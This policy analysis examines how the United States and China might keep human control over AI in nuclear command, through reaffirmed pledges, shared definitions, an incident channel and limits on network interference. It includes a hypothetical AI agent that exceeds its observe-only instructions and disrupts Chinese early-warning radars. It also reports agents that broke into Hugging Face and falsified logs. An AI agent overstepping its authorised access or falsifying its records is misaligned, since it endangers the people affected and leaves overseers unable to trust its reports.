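The Institute for Security and Technology held preparatory talks in Shanghai and Beijing before the May summit. Kelly says in *Ahead of Beijing* that the institute's team discussed the danger of losing control of AI and argued that working together on it was not a concession. After the September summit, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) called for the two governments to talk regularly. The institute's CATALINK project aims to build a communications system resilient enough to help leaders prevent a conflict or stop one from escalating.

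### Repeating the Lima sentence in writing

The easiest step would be a joint text in which Trump and Xi repeat the Lima sentence, because neither country would have to change its weapons or plans. Chatham House suggested this before the Beijing summit, and the three CNAS specialists wrote in Breaking Defense that Trump and Xi should build on the earlier agreement and have their officials work out how to implement it. Washington would get Xi's promise in a document that both leaders had approved, and Beijing would know that the American promise had survived a change of president.

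Trump may not want to endorse something Biden negotiated. But Biden and Xi recorded their agreement only as matching sentences in separate summaries, so Trump could present a joint text as his own achievement. According to The Straits Times, Treasury Secretary Bessent has already described the wider Shenzhen understanding as one of the main successes of Trump's Asian trip, and said competition over AI would not affect it. Since the administration has publicly praised that broad principle, it would find it hard to object to putting the narrower one on nuclear weapons in writing.

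China has little reason to refuse either. Its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a UN meeting in Geneva in June 2026 that weapons should remain under human control, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

The stronger objection is that repeating the sentence would change nothing. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, quoted by Reuters, called the Lima principle an important point of agreement but saw signs that both countries were still integrating AI further into nuclear and related systems. A reaffirmation would not stop that, but it would settle whether "control" or Bessent's weaker word, "involved", applies to nuclear weapons, and it would give officials agreed wording to define.

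Jeong and Yeo, in *Preventing Blind Trust*, want the two presidents to go further and declare that human judgement must be preserved in all military uses of AI. They hope this would also counter automation bias in conventional war. The wider declaration would be harder to draft, because both militaries use software for many tasks that no person approves one by one. Its standard might also be as weak as that of the Shenzhen understanding. The two leaders would do better to keep the sentence on nuclear weapons separate.

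### Defining human control

Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, who takes part in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, wants the United States and China to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control." He warns that without one, each country could use the same language to justify a different degree of machine autonomy.

The dialogue started with each country's experts writing their own glossary, so that each side could see exactly what the other meant by its terms. Brookings (2024) published the American glossary on 30 August 2024, then added nine terms in March 2025 and one in January 2026. Its definitions are unofficial, though some come from government documents.

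The American glossary sets three conditions for meaningful human control. People must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They must know enough about the target, the weapon and the circumstances to be sure the action is lawful. Engineers must have designed and tested the weapon, and the military must have trained its operators, so that the operators can control it effectively. Jeong and Yeo say the term is missing from the American terminology, but the glossary includes it. They are right that the two sides have not agreed on a single glossary.

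These conditions fit a drone operator better than a president. A president with ten minutes and one merged assessment from a computer may make a conscious decision without being well informed, and the definition doesn't specify how much information is enough. It also leaves open whether a leader who switches on an automatic retaliation system in advance is exercising control. A definition for nuclear weapons would have to specify both.

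The Chinese contributions to the exchange with Sisson show how easily terms can mislead. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua writes that nuclear command needs a person either in the loop or on the loop. He probably wants strict human control, since he criticises systems where a person's approval is only symbolic. But a person "on the loop" only supervises the machine, so a human would not be making the decision to launch. Sun also uses "red lines" for military uses of AI that both countries should forbid, whereas his Tsinghua colleague Xiao Qian uses the phrase for subjects too sensitive for them to cooperate on. Two governments working in different languages could easily differ as much over what terms mean.

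An agreed definition would give each government a standard to hold the other to and leave each less free to reinterpret its own promise. Agreeing on one could take years. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty spent several years on a glossary of nuclear terms, which they published in 2015 under China's leadership. It contained more than 200 entries and had little visible effect on policy. Washington and Beijing could avoid this by defining only the few words an agreement would depend on, such as "decision", "control", "recommendation" and "incident".

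Further agreements would also need negotiators with the right expertise. China's Foreign Ministry already handles AI and nuclear weapons in the same arms control department, according to The Straits Times, while Washington divides AI security policy among the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies. The US Treasury, which leads the American side in the current talks, has no particular expertise in nuclear command. China may therefore be better organised for these negotiations, even though it is more secretive about its forces.

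### Using the incident channel for nuclear command

The September fact sheet that promised an incident channel did not define an incident. Most public suggestions about what would count concern civilian accidents. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said one likely trigger would be an AI agent (a program that works through a task on its own) gaining unauthorised access to computers in the other country. He thinks each government would first have to make its AI companies report serious incidents, then agree with the other on how serious an incident must be before they share it, and probably hire technical staff for this work.

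That system would not catch a fault in a nuclear warning network, because no company would be able to report it. The two militaries would have to report such incidents themselves. Sisson told VOA that if an AI incident affected nuclear command, both leaders should hear of it quickly. Chatham House proposes adding AI emergencies to existing crisis procedures and rehearsing them. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, from the AI policy institute IAPS, suggests a permanent dialogue with procedures for giving notice of each incident and reviewing it afterwards. A review could be especially useful because the first account of a software failure is often incomplete.

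The United States and the Soviet Union had similar arrangements. They set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and Washington used it in 1967 to explain fleet movements in the Mediterranean that Moscow might have misread, according to The Watch. Lawfare proposes an "AI Incidents Measures Agreement" modelled on a US-Soviet agreement of September 1971, which contained four duties that matter here:

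- Each side would maintain and improve its own safeguards against the accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.
- Each would immediately report an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war.
- Each would report unidentified objects on its missile warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems or their communications, if they created such a risk.
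- Each would give advance notice of missile launches that went beyond its own territory towards the other.

The third duty already covers most of what an AI clause would need. It applies to interference from any source, so the country whose radar failed would not have to prove that AI was responsible. It also requires the victim to report the interference. An AI version should require the country whose system caused the interference to report it too, because that country may be the only one that knows it was an accident.

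The first duty also has a modern counterpart in "fail-safe" reviews, in which a government examines its own protections against accidental or mistaken nuclear use. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, has discussed these reviews in unofficial talks with Chinese experts. One model is the American review of 1990 to 1992. According to NTI (2026), that review's recommendations took several years and two presidencies to implement, and most are still classified. Experts could first work out joint recommendations that give leaders more time to decide. China could review its own AI in this way without sharing the results, which would suit its secrecy but reassure Washington only a little.

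A US-Soviet agreement of May 1988 made launch notices more precise. Each side must give at least 24 hours' notice of any launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, and state the planned date, launch area and area of impact. Staff at special centres in the two capitals exchange the notices as written messages. When Russia suspended New START in 2023, it said it would keep to the 1988 agreement.

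China accepted a similar duty in October 2009, when it agreed with Russia to exchange notices of ballistic missile and space launches. In 2020, they extended the agreement for ten years. But Russia is a partner, and Beijing may see more risk in notifying the United States. Asia Times calls launch notification the most obvious place to start with China. If the 1988 rule had applied to China, the United States would have known about China's July 2026 submarine test a day in advance.

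### Would Beijing answer?

Chinese officials have repeatedly failed to take American calls during crises. After a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance aircraft collided in April 2001, the US embassy spent hours trying to reach someone in authority. China also suspended the senior defence dialogue after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022. In February 2023 it did not respond to an urgent request for a hotline call about the Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Lessons from a Naval Arms Race* (2025).

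Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, whose January 2026 article Reuters quotes, attributes this to the Chinese system, in which nobody wants to talk to the Americans until the top leaders have decided on a response, which may take days, and junior officers can't act on their own. Doshi (2020) says that most US-China crisis arrangements are weaker than the US-Soviet ones they copy. For example, the agreements on encounters at sea and in the air are less binding and less detailed than the Cold War agreement on naval incidents.

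This is the most serious objection to relying on the channel, but a message in which the Americans admitted a fault of their own would be much more welcome than past calls were. In 2023 China was the accused party and would have had to explain its balloon. Calls have also got through before. Lawfare recounts that in 2020 General Mark Milley, then the top American officer, allegedly assured his Chinese counterpart that the United States would not launch a surprise attack.

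Better design could also help, because a written notice doesn't require anyone to pick up a telephone or improvise an answer. The two governments could agree on a standard form in peacetime, and duty officers could have standing orders to send it, acknowledge it and pass it upwards. Leaders would then only have to decide how to respond once they had the facts. This would address Freeman's point about junior officers, though Beijing could still order its staff to ignore the channel for political reasons, as it did with military talks in 2022.

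Defence Secretary Hegseth and China's defence minister, Dong Jun, agreed in 2025 to set up military channels to defuse any problems. Those channels would be better suited to nuclear incidents than a line run by trade officials. If the governments keep a single AI channel, it should at least have a military officer on duty at each end.

### A disturbed radar network

A hypothetical example shows how the channel might work. During a period of high tension over Taiwan, an American AI agent is mapping Chinese telecommunications, with instructions to observe without changing anything. At 02:10 Beijing time, it enters a relay station, and the data from two early-warning radars stop. The agent's operators did not know that the station also carried radar data.

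Chinese duty officers could find a gap in their warning coverage, and their security software could trace the intrusion to a server rented by an American contractor. An enemy about to launch missiles would want such a gap, so the officers would have reason to fear an attack. If they responded by moving mobile launchers out of their bases, American satellites would notice, and Washington might conclude that China was preparing to fire. The experts in The Straits Times describe a faster variant in which one country's defensive AI reacts automatically, and the other country mistakes the reaction for an attack and retaliates.

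At 02:25 the American operators realise that the agent has exceeded its instructions, and they shut it down. Ten minutes later a duty officer sends a standard message through the channel, identifying the relay, giving the time of the shutdown, and saying that no attack is under way and the cause is still under investigation. The Chinese duty officer acknowledges the message and passes it to the military command.

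Beijing can't take the message on trust, because an attacker would send the same one, but it can check parts of it. The intrusion ended when the Americans said it did, the radar data return, and Chinese satellites detect no launches. Two independent sources now support the American account, and the leaders can speak by telephone within the hour. The channel has given Chinese officers a plausible explanation other than an attack and a way to test it, but not proof that the intrusion was accidental.

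The plan could fail in several ways. If the operators don't realise that the relay serves a nuclear network, they will see no reason to use the channel. A rule to report any serious AI intrusion into the other country's communications would therefore be safer than one limited to known nuclear systems. The agency in charge may also prefer to stay silent rather than admit that it was spying. Its records may also be wrong. In July 2026 nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to VOA. The sender must therefore be able to say in its first message that it doesn't yet know what happened.

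AI-forged messages are another danger. Colin Kahl, who ran the Pentagon's policy office under Biden, proposes in his reply to Sisson that the two sides promise not to imitate each other's official communications and agree on ways to authenticate text and voice. Time is the hardest problem. In the example, the American message arrives after 25 minutes, almost as long as an intercontinental missile would take to cross the Pacific, so the channel can prevent a war only if China's officers are willing to wait for the message.

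### A ban on interference with command networks

A ban on interference would try to prevent the accidents that the incident channel would deal with afterwards. Experts have proposed at least three quite different versions. Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang similarly wants to stop AI from attacking nuclear command on its own. Kahl would add to the Lima statement a mutual promise not to use AI to interfere with nuclear command at all. The broadest version, in Asia Times, would ban any interference, with or without AI.

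Under Sisson's and Jiang's versions, a general could still order an AI attack on China's missile warning network. They would mainly guard against software that exceeds its instructions. Kahl's version would also forbid that order, but would leave human hackers free to do the same damage. Asia Times' version would protect the networks best and be the easiest to enforce, but both militaries would find it the hardest to accept.

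Each country could be more confident that its warning systems would work in a crisis, but would give up part of its plans to disrupt the other's forces in a conventional war.

Kahl himself raises the main objection, that compliance would be hard to verify, and adds that outsiders can't easily tell which military systems contain AI. He therefore favors steps that neither side would regret even if the other cheated. A promise not to use AI to attack nuclear command arguably meets that standard only if a government doesn't want to keep that option for wartime, and both militaries probably do. Sisson's version comes closer, because neither government gains when its own software attacks without orders.

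Sun also sees a problem in the overlap between nuclear and conventional systems, and thinks trying to separate them may be impractical or even counterproductive. He would rather improve each side's ability to judge what an attack means while it is happening. A narrower promise to protect only early-warning satellites and crisis lines could avoid some of the problem. Each government already knows broadly what these are, so neither would have to disclose a secret list of networks.

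This also has a Cold War precedent. In June 1989 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to prevent several dangerous peacetime activities by their armed forces, including interfering with command networks in ways that could injure personnel or damage equipment. The agreement covered physical harm near the other side's forces, so it was much narrower than a ban on attacking warning computers would be, but it shows that rivals can restrict interference without banning the equipment used for it.

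A ban could also give countries more reason to hide accidents than to report them if it treated every AI intrusion into nuclear command as a violation. The text should therefore say that a government does not violate the agreement if it promptly reports and stops an unauthorised intrusion. With that exception, a short declaration like Sisson's seems achievable. Broader bans would probably have to wait until the two militaries had discussed which networks they consider nuclear.

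### Bringing in Russia, Britain and France

The Lima agreement covers only two of the nine nuclear arsenals, and neither is Russia's, the largest. CNAS specialists writing in Breaking Defense want Trump and Xi to persuade other nuclear powers to join. Britain and France would give up nothing, because they already made a broader promise in 2022. If Russia joined, the United States would gain an assurance from Moscow, and China would no longer have to worry about having accepted a rule that Russia had not.

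One route is the P5 process, in which these five powers consult regularly. GCSP's *U.S.-China Expert Meeting on AI and Nuclear Energy* (2026) reports that American and Chinese experts raised it at a meeting in Switzerland and noted that meetings of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had not yet discussed AI and nuclear weapons in any depth. The other route, the dialogue on nuclear risks that Trump, Xi and Putin promised in Shenzhen, leaves out Britain and France.

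Russia might object that it did not write the Lima wording. It might also fear that a pledge would invite questions about the Dead Hand system it inherited from the Soviet Union. The Lima wording would probably let Russia keep that system, which makes Russian agreement easier to get but much less valuable.

A five-power statement might also have little effect on behaviour. The five governments declared in January 2022 that nuclear war must never be fought, but Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks later and repeatedly hinted at its nuclear weapons. The 2022 declaration still has some value. Trump, Xi and Putin chose to repeat it in Shenzhen, and other governments can quote it against anyone who makes nuclear threats. It would be sensible for Trump and Xi to renew their own commitment first and then invite the other three, so that a Russian refusal could not block the bilateral text.

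### A binding treaty

Sun Chenghao comes closest to proposing a treaty. He wants the major powers to agree on which military uses of AI are off limits, warn each other before deploying new systems, and run joint crisis exercises. He thinks these steps, along with work at the United Nations, could eventually lead to binding arrangements. A treaty would be more durable than a political statement, but each side would lose flexibility over a technology whose military value it doesn't yet know.

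American experts are more cautious. Participants at a meeting described by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences (2026) saw opportunities to reduce risks, even though a bilateral arms control agreement might not be imminent. According to VOA, former National Security Council official Chris McGuire thinks the limited results of the September 2026 summit may already be close to the most that relations allow. A treaty banning certain software would also face the inspection problem and need the Senate's consent.

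These objections are much weaker against a binding agreement about warnings. The 1971 agreement was legally binding and had no end date, yet it took effect on signature, without a Senate vote, and provided for no inspections. Each side promised to look after its own weapons and to tell the other about dangerous events, so neither had to inspect the other's bases. An AI agreement could likewise require each side to tell the other about intrusions and faults in warning networks.

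The AI version proposed in Lawfare might also require each government to announce major training runs for new AI models and the deployment of new AI-enabled military systems. The proposal compared the training-run requirement to a Biden order that made American companies report such runs to their own government, but Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Neither military is likely to announce its new systems in advance. These requirements could prevent an otherwise modest agreement.

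The 1971 agreement also grew out of regular arms talks, which Washington and Beijing lack. American and Soviet delegations had been meeting since November 1969 to negotiate limits on strategic weapons, and they worked out the accident rules during those talks. The negotiators knew the weapons and had the authority to discuss them. The SI Dialogue would need people with similar knowledge and authority before it could produce even a short binding text on nuclear command.

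## What could stall the talks in the next year?

The AI talks could fail in 2027 in two ways. One government could break them off, as China did with the nuclear talks in July 2024. Or officials could keep meeting about hackers and model testing but never discuss nuclear weapons, which would be harder to notice because neither government would have to cancel a meeting. Disputes over chips, Taiwan and tariffs could cause a breakdown, and several of them reach a critical point between December 2026 and February 2027. But it looks more likely that the talks will continue without covering nuclear weapons, because the two governments only have to carry on as they are.

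### Chips rented abroad

Chinese companies commonly get around American export controls by renting top American AI chips in foreign data centres. On 16 November 2026, the day Trump left for Asia, the Commerce Department issued rules to restrict this. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides a company headquartered in China with more computing power than roughly 760 of Nvidia's H200 chips. Training a leading model can take tens of thousands of these chips. Exporters also generally need licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where Washington sees a high risk that they will be diverted to China.

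The US rules on remote access to advanced chips could cut China off from a large share of its advanced computing power. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that China would get nearly a third of that power from rented foreign data centres by the end of 2027. The same article describes a tacit bargain behind the trade truce, in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions and China kept supplying critical minerals. China's Commerce Ministry said the rules departed from the "important consensus" between the two leaders and threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

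Suspending the AI talks would be one of the countermeasures that would hurt China least, since it would lose no exports. The US Treasury runs the talks and, Mint reports, directed and drafted the rules with the National Security Council, although the Commerce Department issued them. Beijing might therefore see suspending the talks as a natural response, and Chinese officials may find it hard to believe that chips and AI safety are separate subjects. However, Treasury Secretary Bessent could ease enforcement of the rules if they threatened his talks.

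By early December Beijing had not carried out its threat, but the rules had hardly begun to apply. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain approval, according to NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole*. If the rules took effect on 19 November as planned, that period ends on 17 February 2027. China's restraint in November is therefore weak evidence of what it will do once its companies start losing access. It would be an early warning if Chinese delegates raised chips in the AI talks, as they did in Geneva in 2024.

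### Nvidia and the new Congress

Trump can relax a Commerce Department rule at any time, but he would need Congress to relax a law. A scandal at Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, has made such a law more likely. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November after acknowledging a relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive at the Singapore data-centre company Megaspeed. American officials suspect her of working for Chinese intelligence and are investigating whether Megaspeed smuggled chips to China. Megaspeed says its business is lawful, according to WGCU's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026). Jensen Huang has told Congress that he doesn't believe Alice Huang was a spy.

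Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang on 23 November after Trump intervened, which angered members of both parties. On 3 December, Huang conceded to a Senate committee that Chinese buyers had probably obtained Nvidia chips improperly, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Jensen Huang concedes that computers with Nvidia’s chips have been improperly diverted* (2026).

The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes four bills. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a larger role in changes to chip export rules, making it harder for a president to loosen them as part of a deal with Xi. The Chip Security Act would make companies track where their chips go, and the Match Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales of chipmaking machines. The Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department clear legal authority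 over rented computing power.

Supporters hope to attach these measures to the annual defence bill. Trump would find that bill hard to veto because he wants its money for the armed forces and the Iran war, says Darrell West of the Brookings Institution in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, puts the chance that at least a couple of the measures pass as high as 65 per cent. As an advocate, he may be too hopeful, but Nvidia's resistance has weakened. On 30 November the company suggested it might support some limits.

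The next Congress will probably press harder. Democrats won the November elections and will have at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, plans public hearings on Nvidia and the administration starting in January (WXXI News, *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security*, 2026).

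Months of hearings about Chinese espionage could make any agreement with Beijing look suspect, and a strict law would take away a concession that Trump might have offered. Neither can stop Bessent from meeting Chinese officials. The text of the defence bill will be the first real indication of how far Congress wants to go.

The Democrats' victory could, however, make the nuclear issue easier to negotiate. In June Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, introduced two bills meant to preserve human judgement and accountability as the military adopts AI, according to Frudd's report for The Epoch Times. Neither has passed, but the bills suggest that a Congress determined to keep chips from China might still accept a shared promise about human control.

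### Did Chinese companies copy American models?

American officials accuse Chinese companies of training their AI models on American ones. A developer can do this through distillation, which means putting a very large number of questions to a rival's model and training its own on the answers. Distillation can reproduce much of an expensive model's ability at a fraction of the cost. Beijing rejected the accusation in July 2026 (Xu, 2026, *China condemns US over new Section 301 tariffs*).

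The charge could hinder Bessent's plan for the two countries to compare their testing methods. American companies that believe Chinese rivals are copying them will be reluctant to explain their tests, because doing so could reveal what a model can do and where its defences are weak. Chinese companies may suspect that questions about their training methods are meant to collect evidence for sanctions.

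So far, the dispute seems to have done little harm to the talks. The New York meeting took place two months after Beijing's denial. But American officials have kept criticizing Chinese models in general. According to Frudd, Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that Chinese models were "dangerous" and behind AI-based attacks. According to Quartz, Washington was also considering limits in July on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, while Beijing was discussing limits on foreign access to its most capable models. Sanctions on a leading Chinese AI company would be much more serious than another accusation, and Beijing might well respond by withdrawing its technical experts.

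The dispute over copying has little to do with nuclear command, but at present a quarrel over one subject could stop work on all of them. If the two governments had separate groups for each subject, military officers could continue to discuss warning systems even if an exchange about chatbots collapsed over copying.

### Taiwan

In 2024 China suspended its nuclear talks with the United States over about $1 billion in approved arms sales to Taiwan. Trump now has to decide whether to approve a $14 billion package that includes air defence missiles and would be the largest American arms sale to Taiwan. In mid-September 2026 Beijing reportedly warned that it would cancel Xi's visit to Washington if Trump approved it, according to *Arms, chips and communiqués* (2026).

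Trump met Xi without approving the arms sale to Taiwan. The American ambassador to China said Trump had described such sales as routine and asked Xi whether China would like to buy American weapons too (Finley, 2026, *White House jokes that Trump could sell weapons to China and Taiwan*). In Shenzhen, Xi urged the United States to do the "right thing" on Taiwan and avoid major setbacks in the relationship (The Straits Times, 2026, *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan*).

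Trump had still not decided on the package after the Shenzhen meeting. Zack Cooper of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, called it "probably the most important issue to watch" and did not expect an announcement for at least a month, according to Fakti.bg's *Expert*. Trump has avoided a crisis by postponing the decision from one summit to the next, but he will have less reason to wait after he and Xi meet in Miami in December.

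Approving a large arms sale to Taiwan might not end the AI talks. The administration cleared an $11 billion package in December 2025, and Xi still welcomed Trump to Beijing five months later. This precedent is only partly reassuring, because the two countries had no official AI or nuclear talks at the time for Beijing to suspend. A large sale would probably damage the dialogue on nuclear risks that Trump, Xi and Putin promised in Shenzhen more than the SI Dialogue, because the nuclear dialogue has no date and China can postpone it without canceling anything.

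If the administration formally notifies Congress of the sale, a protest alone from the Chinese Foreign Ministry would be routine. A statement that China was "holding off" on consultations, the phrase the ministry used in 2024, would be a sign that the talks could stall.

### The trade truce

The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. The AI talks depend on it more than on anything else, because the same officials run both the trade and AI talks. If they stopped meeting about tariffs, the AI talks might stop too.

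On 25 November the United States proposed a new 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods and said the rate could rise to 40 per cent if the trade talks collapsed. An American official said the higher rate might apply if Beijing broke last year's trade deal (*Trump seeks to keep leverage over Xi with 40% China tariff threat*, Business Standard). Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, said the 20 per cent rate fell within what China had already accepted (*China says reserves right to take 'measures' after new US tariffs*, The New Indian Express). China objected and reserved the right to respond, but asked for more talks. It also wants Washington to implement a tariff cut on $30 billion of goods that the two sides agreed in September (*China firmly opposes U.S. additional tariffs on China, other economies*, Xinhua, 2026).

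Neither government seems to want another trade war. The Standard's *Trump's new tariffs aim to prise global trade from China's grip* points out that the cost of living was voters' main grievance when they defeated Trump's party in November, so he has reason to avoid tariffs that raise prices. A Chinese airline has also just agreed to buy 50 Boeing aircraft. China's restrictions on minerals helped force Washington to back down in 2025, so Trump knows the harm another trade war could do.

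Another extension of the tariff deal is therefore the most likely outcome, but it may be short. China has suspended its ban on selling several critical minerals to the United States only until 27 January. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund notes in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that this date roughly matches the end of the tariff deal. A series of two-month extensions would keep trade going, but trade negotiators would spend most of their time on the next deadline, leaving little for AI and perhaps none for nuclear command. If the tariff deal isn't extended by 10 January, or China lets its mineral ban return, the AI talks will be in serious trouble.

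### The evidence against a breakdown

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days after the Commerce Department announced the chip rules, and Bessent afterwards described an understanding on military AI. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) reports that China extended the pause on 24 November even though it was still protesting against the rules. A year and a half earlier, the two countries had responded to each other's measures with tariffs above 100 per cent. Both now seem willing to protest and keep the option of retaliating while they continue to meet.

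Bessent also says the understanding on military AI has "nothing to do with competition". His claim has some logic, because neither a promise of human involvement nor the incident channel changes which country is ahead. According to The Straits Times, he added that Trump and Xi did not discuss the Nvidia affair.

But Bessent negotiated with China, so he has a reason to call the results durable. Chinese officials have not said publicly that they consider AI safety separate from chips, and their behaviour in Geneva suggests they consider the two linked. Both leaders also had a reason to avoid a quarrel in November, because they planned to meet again in December. Cooper expects tensions to grow over the next few months. The evidence supports confidence that the talks will survive until the Miami summit and for some weeks afterwards, but the evidence that they will survive until the spring of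 2027 is much weaker.

### Talks that never reach nuclear weapons

Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng lead the AI talks, and neither has authority over nuclear forces. Bessent manages relations with China as a whole, so he must divide his attention between nuclear command and issues such as soybeans, aircraft and rare earths. He is also in a dispute with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. In November he blamed Lutnick's department for acting too slowly against Megaspeed, and Trump acknowledged the tension, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026). If Bessent lost influence or left, the talks would lose their main American sponsor, and no defence official is yet involved who could keep nuclear weapons on the agenda.

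China's reported preference for technical talks could help the dialogue survive, because engineers comparing test methods attract less attention than ministers and have fewer reasons to walk out over Taiwan. But it could also keep nuclear weapons off the agenda. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told Quartz before the September meeting that he expected the two sides to try to agree on basic terms, such as the definition of a frontier AI model (one of the most capable general models of its time). A program that looks for missile launches in satellite data is not a frontier model. If the delegations limit the talks to frontier models, they could work together for years without discussing nuclear warning systems.

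Technical talks would help with nuclear command only if engineers from the armed forces took part, and neither government has announced that it will send any. No public statement explains who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

The dialogue on nuclear risks promised in the Shenzhen declaration would be a more obvious place to discuss AI in nuclear weapons systems, but it has no date or format. Cooper thinks the three leaders only repeated earlier statements and reached no real agreement. The US-China AI dialogue does not have nuclear weapons on its agenda, and the promised nuclear dialogue does not mention AI, so each group of officials can reasonably assume that the other is responsible for command systems.

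Nobody has put the Shenzhen understanding on military AI in writing, which makes the gap harder to close. Officials need an instruction, not just a television interview, before they raise a sensitive subject with a rival. Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for the relationship, but Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* notes that its contents and timetable remain unspecified. The plan would be a convenient place for the sentence from Lima or a clearer version of what Bessent described. If its coverage of AI is limited to hackers and model testing, the two governments will probably have settled on talks that leave out nuclear weapons.

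The lists of delegates will be just as informative. If a Pentagon official, a Chinese military officer or someone from the Foreign Ministry's arms control department attended, that would suggest nuclear command was at least under discussion. Another round with only trade and technology officials would suggest it was not, even if both sides described the talks warmly afterwards.

### The calendar for 2027

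| Date | Event | What to watch |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | G20 summit in Miami, where Trump and Xi plan to meet | Any written text on AI and nuclear weapons |
| December 2026 | Congress works on the annual defence bill | New chip controls |
| 3 January 2027 | The new Congress takes office | Hearings on Nvidia and China |
| 10 January | The trade truce expires | An extension, and its length |
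| 19 January | Public comments on the chip rules close | Whether Washington softens the rules |
| 27 January | China's pause on its mineral ban ends | Whether the ban returns |
| About 17 February | Existing data centres need approval to go on serving Chinese companies | Chinese retaliation |
| Autumn 2027 | Communist Party congress in Beijing | New negotiators, and less appetite for risk |

Five of these dates fall within a period of about six weeks in early 2027, so a problem with one could easily spread to the others. For example, Beijing could let the mineral ban return in late January to pressure Washington before the data-centre deadline in February, and Trump could respond with the 40 per cent tariff.

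After February, the talks could stall because Trump and Xi will have fewer occasions to meet. Nearly every step on AI so far has come from a summit or the preparations for one. If the Miami meeting goes ahead, the two leaders will have met four times in 2026. The main gatherings already planned for 2027 are the Asia-Pacific summit in Vietnam and the G20 in Britain. Without a visit in the first half of the year, officials would have to make progress with no leaders' meeting to prepare for, which they failed to do after Geneva.

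The Communist Party chooses its leadership at a congress every five years, and the next is due in the autumn of 2027. Chinese officials tend to avoid risks in the months before a congress, since a concession to Washington could hurt their careers. China's chief negotiator, He Lifeng, will be 72, above the party's customary retirement age, so he may also have to be replaced. Xi could still approve a short sentence, but officials negotiating a detailed rule would probably have to start before that summer.
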